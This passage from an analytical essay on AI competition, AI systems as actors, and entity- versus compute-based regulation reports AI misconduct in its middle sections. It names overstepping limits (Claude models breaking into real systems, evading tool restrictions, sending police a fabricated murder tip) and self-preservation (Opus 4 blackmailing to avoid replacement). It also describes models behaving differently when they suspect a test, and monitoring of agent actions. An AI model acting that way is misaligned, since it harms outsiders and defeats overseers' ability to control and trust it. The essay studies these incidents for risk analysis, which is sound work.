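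Leaders matter on average, but it is hard to tell which ones do. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. An analyst could therefore be right that a change of chief executive at an AI company will matter without knowing whether it will make things better or worse.

The study is good evidence against the claim that it never matters who decides. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the limits on democratic leaders come mostly from inside their own countries. A country also survives slow growth, whereas a company that falls far enough behind may run out of money. For AI developers, the more useful lesson is to ask who can overrule the leader. A chief executive's character probably matters more if they can reject safety advice and the board rarely intervenes than if several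 people have a veto.

### Valuable technologies that people turned down

If profitable or useful technologies always get built, there should be no examples of societies leaving large benefits unclaimed. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has looked for such examples. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated, with rough estimates of the value at stake.

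| Technology | Estimated value given up | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Human challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a bad trial than from blocking a good one |

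In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works. Nobody ran one for Covid-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines that companies had tested in the usual way.

Geoengineering is the most striking case because one country could do it alone. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year, and a large country could gain at least tens of billions. No large country has done it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small, and most climate scientists oppose the research. Without that research, the estimate of its value is also somewhat uncertain. A government that declines a technology because it might be dangerous could simply be acting in its own interest.

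AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises a related doubt, which it considers the most serious, about whether anyone in a position to act was strongly tempted. Much of the benefit would have gone to the public. A vaccine company that got its product approved two months earlier, for example, would have saved many lives without necessarily earning much more. AI companies probably have a stronger temptation, since they can charge for what they build. By the end of July 2026, about 40 per cent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

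These cases also involve little rivalry. Italy can ban nuclear power and buy electricity from elsewhere without falling behind France in any way that matters much to Italians. So the cases are evidence against the idea that people will build anything valuable enough, but they hardly test the idea that rivals overtake whoever holds back. Weapons would be a better test, but AI Impacts lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which some countries have declined, among the cases it has not investigated. It also mentions a bad precedent, the Soviet Union's secret research on biological weapons.

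The cases show that limiting the use of a technology can slow its development, because companies learn to build things cheaply by building a lot of them. Each doubling of nuclear capacity used to reduce the cost of a plant, until regulation and protests from around 1970 meant that fewer plants were built and companies had fewer chances to learn. Limiting use would slow AI less if developers can make a dangerous system without selling many earlier ones. It is also easier to see that someone is building a nuclear power station than to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine. Restraint by most AI developers might not be enough either, because a single system might cause a global disaster, whereas the danger from nuclear plants grows roughly in proportion to their number.

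One person can also undo restraint. For decades, climate scientists didn't consider geoengineering a respectable subject to study. Around 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had increased more than twentyfold. The taboo had delayed this research by about thirty years, even if, as a determinist could say, somebody was bound to break it eventually. In AI, even a one-year delay would be a long time.

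### The appeals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made the replaceability argument in a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

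As The Decoder pointed out, they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet. They disagreed among themselves about much else. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, thought the statement played down the danger.

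OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* still opposed a general pause. Meanwhile the companies continued development, and OpenAI and Anthropic resumed most of the work they had paused.

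Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slow down. But the statement also fits a less difficult situation, in which each company would gladly slow down if it could be sure the others would too. Armstrong and colleagues' model can produce either situation. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and enmity of 1, a team will cut its safety to 0.82 even if its rival keeps complete safety. With enmity of 0.5, it will keep complete safety as long as its rival does. Companies in the less difficult situation mainly need a way to check on one another. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they also need penalties, because each would cheat if it could.

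We can't tell from what executives say which situation they are in. A chief executive who wanted to slow down but couldn't would say that no company can do it alone, and so would one who had no intention of slowing down but wanted to sound responsible. Asking the government to develop tools for later use would also require little of either of them. We can't learn much from the number of signatures either. By one count that thezvi quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening, but people may have had many reasons for not signing within a day.

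Their companies' behaviour is better evidence, and it suggests that competition leaves some room for choice. OpenAI paused training in September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, even though both decisions gave rivals a chance to catch up. However, the pause was short, and OpenAI was already selling an earlier Astra. No leading developer has tried stopping for a year, so nobody knows whether one could survive it, but investors and customers might plausibly leave.

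Some of the pressure comes from decisions that people could change. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, mentioned antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need a government's permission, and a government could give it. Fear of China is harder to remove, because no American company or regulator can promise that a Chinese developer will cooperate. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe give examples of rival states reaching agreements about dangerous technologies, including the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

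The appeals are therefore evidence that competition constrains some decisions and leaves others open. Competition probably does prevent any one developer from abandoning the most advanced work for long. It has much less influence over whether a developer delays a particular model by a month, how much it spends on monitoring, or whether it supports rules that would bind both it and its rivals. Support for such rules is the best test of the executives' sincerity. If a government offers an enforceable agreement covering all the main competitors and a company lobbies against it, that company can no longer blame competition, unless it has a good objection to the terms.

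By September, industry and government were each waiting to some extent for the other to act. The employees had asked Washington to act. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the developers to work together, and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

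## When AI systems themselves make the decisions

The actors considered so far have nearly all been people or organisations, and AI has been something they build, sell, steal or race to develop. That division is getting harder to maintain because developers now give AI agents a goal and let them work out how to reach it, so the agents themselves make some of the choices that lead to harm or prevent it. An analyst has to decide whether to treat such a system as another actor or as a tool.

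### What would make a system an actor

A machine shows signs of being an actor when it selects among options, pursues an aim across several steps, and tries something else when it meets an obstacle. A car's satnav arguably does all three. It picks a route, keeps to the same destination for dozens of turns, and finds another way round a traffic jam. Hardly anyone would call a satnav an actor, so these features must come in degrees.

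*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists seven capacities: representing the surroundings and the available behaviours, having goals, estimating how well each behaviour would serve them, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room each have several of these capacities to a small degree. Today's AI agents have much more agency, though people still set most of their goals. For example, a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi decides when to brake.

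Torres drew the line between tools and agents at human-level intelligence. From that level up, a system makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. That threshold was reasonable in 2016, but it is hard to apply because AI abilities are so uneven. The best models beat most experts at some tasks, yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models tested on the group's own work in November 2026 met its standard for employees. Requiring a system to have its own goals is also stricter than what we require of people, since a soldier who follows an order is still an actor even though somebody else chose the aim.

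A more practical test for risk analysis is whether an analyst could know everything the people decided and still not know whether harm would follow. If so, the system's behaviour needs studying separately. Dice would pass that test too, so the behaviour must also depend on the system's aim and circumstances in a way an analyst can investigate. The satnav fails the test because its designers fixed how it ranks routes.

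### The case against calling software an actor

The main objection to describing AI systems as decision-makers is that it hides the people who are answerable for the software. For example, a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence and made the airline pay. The chatbot could not have compensated the customer or been deterred by a penalty, while the airline had chosen to use it and could correct it.

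This is a strong argument about who should pay, but it doesn't settle who or what made the choice. When a delivery driver runs a red light, the employer may have to pay even though the driver made the choice. An analyst can likewise treat an AI system as an actor and still hold its developer fully responsible for what the system does.

The objection is stronger as a warning about habits. Wording matters here, as it did in the coding of the MIT repository, because a reader who is told that "the AI did it" may not ask who deployed it.

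### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, provides a test of both views. It describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or a pass, and evaded the limits on one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

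In the case that drew the most attention, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a website run by the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police. Several people made decisions before and after the model did, although the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) presents the model as the only culprit. The details of the instructions in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

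| Who | What they did | What another choice would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The people who wrote the task | Told the model to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. They ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms | A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip if the model had obeyed it |
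| The people who allowed internet access | Let the model work on live websites | On a copy of the website, the tip would have reached nobody |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chose to fill in the form, invented the contents and sent it | It could have chosen a harmless task or stopped before sending |
| The people responsible for monitoring and disclosure | Took until October to tell the police | The police could have dealt with the tip in July |

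Some gap in the instructions was unavoidable, because no list of prohibitions can cover every web page. People who instruct employees rely on their judgement for the same reason. Someone hired to try out websites would probably have realised that inventing evidence about a murder was wrong, even though nobody had mentioned it. Calling the model an actor at least identifies the failure as one of judgement, in a case nobody had foreseen. The people who connected the model to live websites were relying on its judgement, and the objection is right that this was their decision.

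The false tip is weaker evidence that Claude is an actor than some of the less newsworthy cases. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when the model can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. But nothing seems to have been blocking Claude when it wrote to the police.

Anthropic told the police about the false homicide tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip had been sent 81 days earlier, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Late detection and late reporting are different failures, probably by different people, since engineers decide what the monitoring looks for and managers decide when to tell outsiders. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного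 інтелекту*, writes that Anthropic found the problems in a review that began in July. The date the review reached this tip would show how much of the delay each group was responsible for.

The police, at least, addressed the people behind the systems. Their statement said that technology companies must stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

### Different people, similar behaviour

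Two other sets of incidents help to separate the model's part from the people's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

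Anthropic was slow to find these cases too. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three of the cases in July. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage of that search flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found nothing else as serious.

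In the other set, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately enabled the internet connection for a test of Claude Mythos 5, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

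The three incidents involved different human errors: incomplete instructions, a technical mistake, and a policy that the institute has since dropped. Claude models overstepped in all three, which suggests that correcting any one error would not have been enough. But every incident required a live connection, and removing it would have protected outsiders whatever the models tried to do.

The institute's test also shows that studying the model can provide a rough estimate of how often it oversteps, which research on the testers' motives could not. The testers had made the same basic choices for all 43 runs, but the model overstepped in only nine, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

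### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

AI systems are also making more of the decisions inside the companies that build them. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that would help outsiders follow what developers are doing. The others are how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

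IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26 per cent figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and grouped them under 542 headings at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator graded each on Epoch AI's scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

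Anthropic's model was therefore grading its own contribution. If it overrated that contribution in both months, 26 per cent is too high, but the rise may still be real. The measured rise could also be steeper than the underlying change, because a task counts as AI-led only once it passes a threshold, and many tasks may have been just below it in February.

Claude can lead a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster or making a quarter of the important decisions. If the tasks it leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now take none, and nothing else got faster, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

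People also still chose what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which people gave Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rules. The agents designed every experiment themselves. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

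Smaller decisions are also moving to the model. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's next step to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time with the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent with the best model of April 2026. Because the moments were picked for the researchers' mistakes, the researchers were bound to do badly, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than either percentage.

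A developer is harder to analyse as an actor when its AI systems make decisions. A person supervising a task can stop it only if they look at what the system is doing. In August, Anthropic's software blocked over 20,000 agent actions, about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion. A second system, which examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. For most of the rest, whoever set the monitoring rules made the last human decision, perhaps months earlier.

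### Studying an actor by testing it

An analyst predicts what a person will do by looking at their motives, past conduct and incentives. All of these can mislead when the actor is an AI model.

The best-known example concerns motives. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96 per cent of scenarios in 2025 tests where it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In a person, this would look like fear of being replaced. But Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way. If Anthropic's explanation is right, an analyst who assumed that the model wanted to survive would have predicted the blackmail but recommended the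 wrong remedy, which was to reassure the model rather than change its training.

Past conduct is a poor guide to how AI systems will behave, because developers replace their models every few months and a new model may behave differently from the last. Copies of one model, however, resemble each other far more than people do. In Torres's example of 500 people with buttons, each had an independent 1 per cent chance of pressing by mistake, so somebody almost certainly would. If 500 copies of one model had the buttons instead, and the only risk was a 1 per cent chance that they shared a flaw which made them press, then either all of them would press or none would. The average number of presses is five in both cases. The copies are safer if a single press is enough to cause a catastrophe, but where harms add up, as with fraud, 500 simultaneous cases could overwhelm defences that would cope with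 five separate ones.

A fine may change what a company does, but it is no incentive for a model that owns no money. Rewards during training shaped the model's behaviour, so an analyst has to ask what the developer rewarded.

The alternative is to test propensities directly by putting the model in a situation many times and counting what it does. Anthropic researchers look for specific failures, such as altering records or hiding a code change, so that others can measure them. A 2025 pilot risk report from Anthropic covers only harm caused mainly by the model's own actions and leaves out deliberate misuse by people. In that report, the model takes the place that a threat actor has in other risk estimates. Here actor-centred and technology-centred analysis both test the model, the first for what it tends to do and the second for what it can do.

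Testers can also change one fact in a situation and have a model decide again. After the break-ins, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its actions. An analyst studying OpenAI's training pause can't rerun the managers' September decisions in this way.

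But propensity tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does nothing harmful in 10,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, or 300 harmful actions in a million uses. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In Anthropic's 2025 research, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated the situation was real, but in only about 7 per cent of those in which it stated it was being tested.

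The scenarios are open to dispute. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described one in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a simulated Anthropic chief executive told it to stop. Because researchers construct these situations deliberately, the Bureau asked what they can prove and what incentives the company has. The lead researcher replied that they still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. Both points seem fair. A constructed scenario can show that a behaviour is possible but gives little idea of how often those circumstances will arise.

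More realistic tests would help but are more dangerous. In October 2026 AI agents tried to exploit flaws in Epoch AI's website during an alignment evaluation run by another organisation. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders, but it may also make the tests easier for a model to recognise, and customers will still use Claude on the real internet.

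### The "Digital Gorilla"

If AI systems act, the law might have to treat them as actors. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced systems this way. They think lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because each comparison brings its own rules and those rules conflict. They would instead treat AI as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They map how the four hold economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and want checks and balances among them like those a constitution sets between branches of government.

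They argue that AI systems have power, whatever they are like inside, because they screen job applicants, decide on loans and make trades with little human involvement. The argument takes no position on whether such systems are conscious, and its proponents do not want them to become legal persons. The law already treats companies as actors without supposing that companies have feelings.

The proposal helps people notice harms that ordinary legal claims miss. A person can complain that an AI system unfairly refused them a loan, but no particular person can complain that one model has changed what millions of people read. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also point out that the law on government decisions assumes a human official who can give reasons, which is a problem if an AI system made the decision.

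The comparison with companies is less convincing. A court can fine a company, question its directors or dissolve it. A model has no assets or directors, so any check on it has to work through the company that built or used it, and the law already counts that company as an actor. It is also unclear whether the fourth actor would be a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, a single running copy of it, or a system built on it, such as a bank's loan system. Copies of one model may work for two rival companies and for the agency that regulates them.

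Having power is also different from making choices. A simple formula used to reject loan applicants affects many people but makes no choices. Claude's false tip affected almost nobody, but the model had chosen the task, the form and the story. A law based on power would cover the formula and might not cover the tip, while a law based on choice would do the opposite.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' own comparison with cryptocurrency suggests a more modest solution. Courts and regulators struggled for years over whether cryptocurrency was money, property or a commodity, until Britain recognised it as a new form of property, without having to treat it as an actor.

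Air Canada still couldn't use its defence under the proposal, which rules out personhood for AI systems. But a company in trouble would probably argue that an AI system recognised as a power in its own right was at least partly to blame. Bills that would make developers liable for what their models do avoid this argument. In the Philadelphia case, treating the AI system as a fourth actor would have added little, because the police already knew which company to hold responsible and needed it to tell them sooner.

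## Regulating developers instead of models

When Claude sent its false tip, the Philadelphia police complained about the company, because a company can answer a complaint and change what it does. Legislators who want to prevent such harm can write rules for AI models, for their uses, or for the companies that develop the models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for rules that apply to companies. Their argument applies actor-centred analysis to lawmaking, though they don't use the term. Ball has since worked at the White House and then joined OpenAI, one of the companies such a law would cover.

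### What triggers a rule and what it requires

Model-based regulation covers AI models with certain properties, such as the amount of computing power used to train them. Use-based regulation covers activities, such as screening job applicants, whichever model is used. Entity-based regulation covers companies with certain features, such as a large research budget. Road safety law uses all three approaches. Heavy lorries have to pass stricter inspections than cars, everyone has to slow down near a school, and in many countries a haulage company needs a licence.

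Every such rule has a trigger, which determines who or what it covers, and a requirement, which is what those covered must do. The trigger can be a property of a model even when the requirement concerns the company. For example, a law could require every company that has trained at least one very large model to vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan want triggers based mainly on companies, and requirements that cover a company's activities as a whole, including how it tests its models. They would accept a mixed design like this law as a step in that direction.

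Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators were considering until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. "Decision" included small choices that contribute to a larger one. If an employer advertised a job on social media, the site's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement, so the employer might have had to write an assessment of the algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business in this position. By their own account the bill exempted small businesses, but a larger employer would have had the problem.

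They have a better objection when the danger is deception. A model acquires a tendency to deceive while its developer is training it, and customers usually can't detect the tendency, let alone remove it. Rules for customers would come too late, and the model may deceive the customers themselves.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a model-based trigger. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, to train. This figure is a total for the whole training run, although Ball and Ramakrishnan wrongly give it as a rate per second. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take nearly four months to reach it. Legislators later added a second condition, that the training had cost at least $100 million. Without it, the bill would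 have covered more and more ordinary models as computing got cheaper.

The bill's supporters wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, and used 10^26 operations of training compute as a rough description of it. Nobody had evidence that models become dangerous at that threshold. This is not an objection in itself, because laws often use stand-ins, such as a minimum driving age for maturity. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a poor stand-in and getting worse.

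Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and the model did better when given more time to think. Its abilities therefore depended partly on the computing power used to run it, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

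Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a successful training run, 3 × 10^25 on earlier failed attempts, and 2 × 10^25 on generating artificial training text. The total is 8 × 10^25 if only the successful run counts and 13 × 10^25 if everything does, so the counting rule could determine whether the model exceeds the limit. Counting would be harder still for a model that keeps learning after its release. Legislators could decide what to count, but states might choose different rules, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the limit.

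A law could instead name the dangerous property and cover any model that, for example, deceives its developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would discourage developers from looking for the property, because a company could stay outside the law by never testing for deception. Testers also disagree about how to measure such properties. One purpose of the regulation is to find out more about them, so it makes little sense to require that knowledge before the law can apply.

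### Risks that are not properties of a model

Some dangers depend on how a company behaves, and testing its models would not reveal them. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer discovers a powerful training method and guards it badly, so a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. In another, the developer doesn't vet its staff properly and one of them sabotages its safety systems. A company might also quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such failures.

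Models can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer has a very capable AI agent and has made sure that it contains no unpublished information about biological weapons. The developer also has a weaker model that contains such information but can't do much with it. Each might pass its own tests, even though the agent could get the missing information from the weaker model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. What a company does after shipping a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's mistakes can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. AI companies seem closer to banks, because they keep changing their models and safeguards after release. The comparison also fits the September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research model reached the internet, because rules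 that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered it.

Rules that apply to each new model also have to define "new". GPT-6.1 Astra was a later version of Astra, and developers also make smaller changes all the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in any of its models, with an extra report before it takes a particularly risky step. It would then make no legal difference whether the step was a new model or a change to an old one.

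This is the most convincing part of their case, but it supports entity-based requirements more than entity-based triggers. A legislature could use training compute to decide which companies to cover and still require those companies to guard their secrets and vet their staff.

### A line at $1 billion

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for the trigger. A law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research and development aimed at general AI models that can reason and adapt about as well as a typical person, or better. The amount is only an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on computing power alone.

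They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American companies were developing the most advanced models. A high threshold would spare startups and let a government with few technical experts concentrate on those companies. They also expect to revise it less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models. Legislators can also follow changes in budgets more easily than changes in training methods.

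The claim about speed seems right about which companies lead, but less so about how much they spend. If research budgets keep growing, a fixed threshold of $1 billion will eventually cover companies well behind the leaders, just as SB 1047's would have. The sample wording would also require a large technology company to decide which of its thousands of engineers work on models with roughly human abilities, and the company could argue for a low figure. A private company's accounts may also be no easier to inspect than its training runs.

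A developer that spends $3 billion could try to evade the rule by dividing its work among four subsidiaries that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators, for example, can treat companies under common control as one. There are also so few leading AI developers that such an attempt would be conspicuous. The reply works for sham subsidiaries, but it is less clear how the law should treat an independently owned startup that does most of its research for one large customer.

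### Dangerous models from behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers whom the law doesn't cover. They accept that entity-based regulation would then be insufficient, but think it would still be necessary because the most advanced companies would keep creating new kinds of risk. They admit they have no very good answer to the risks from developers outside the law. Strict rules about who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and would probably fail unless other countries adopted them too. They prefer heavy spending on defences, partly with the help of the most advanced models.

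The best evidence on how quickly abilities spread concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six months. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

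OpenAI released Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models stay as far behind as they are now, one will match Astra in general ability in about December, and in cybersecurity in March or April 2027. The later date is the relevant one for Astra's rating, and it gives defenders about twice as long. Either way, a law requiring OpenAI to protect such a model carefully would keep other people from having the same abilities for only months.

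This is a serious limit on entity-based regulation, but it isn't a reason to prefer a compute threshold. A company can be behind the frontier without being small. Amazon is behind with Ergo, for example, and would still be far above the $1 billion line. The company behind Kimi is in China, where an American law has little force whether its threshold is set in dollars or computing operations. Neither kind of threshold would normally cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards, since that takes little money or computing power. Covering that person would require a rule about use or possession.

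The short gap also makes reports from the leading companies more useful, because they give advance notice of what anyone will soon be able to download. Hospitals and software companies have a few months to prepare if a developer has to disclose that its model can break into well-defended systems. Quarterly reports could come too late for that, so it matters that Ball and Ramakrishnan would also require disclosures between the regular dates.

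### The case for counting operations

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). To trigger regulation, its draft preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) supported that preference in their comments on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments, but Arnold and Bernardo wrote them in a personal capacity.

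Arnold and Bernardo argue that the special problems of advanced models come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. A good threshold should be clear, measurable and easy to verify, and it should rise and fall with the risk. They think compute meets these criteria best. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, even when models can think for longer, because with equal thinking time the model with more training tends to do better. Developers would also find it hard to avoid using the compute they need. In their view, questions about what to count rarely matter, since most models are far above or below the threshold.

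They know that some small models are very capable, and they recommend testing capabilities as well. Compute would be a first filter, and tests would then show which of the large models are dangerous. This would largely answer the complaint that compute thresholds cover too many models, but nobody would have to test a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

Arnold and Bernardo put most weight on keeping the thresholds up to date, and expect a law to fail if it has no way to do so. They say SB 1047 had no such provision apart from an adjustment for inflation. But the bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds, including one for models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million. The old definition would have remained only until the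 agency acted.

### What California's law covers

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It is a good test of both arguments because it uses a model and a company in the same trigger. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the definitions:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
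- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power itself.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the rules by splitting itself up. The rules cover only developers that use the computing power themselves, which protects people who make small changes to someone else's model. Legislators added a revenue test in mid-2025 to avoid burdening smaller startups. An analysis for the California Assembly gives the threshold at that time as $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million.

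The table applies three triggers to four invented developers. It assumes that any training run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | $1 billion in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $4 billion on research, earns $6 billion, largest training run 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Spends $2 billion on research, earns nothing yet, largest training run 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered, with lighter duties | Covered |
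| Spends $600 million on research, earns $800 million, largest training run 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered, with full duties | Not covered |
| Spends $5 million fine-tuning a large open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

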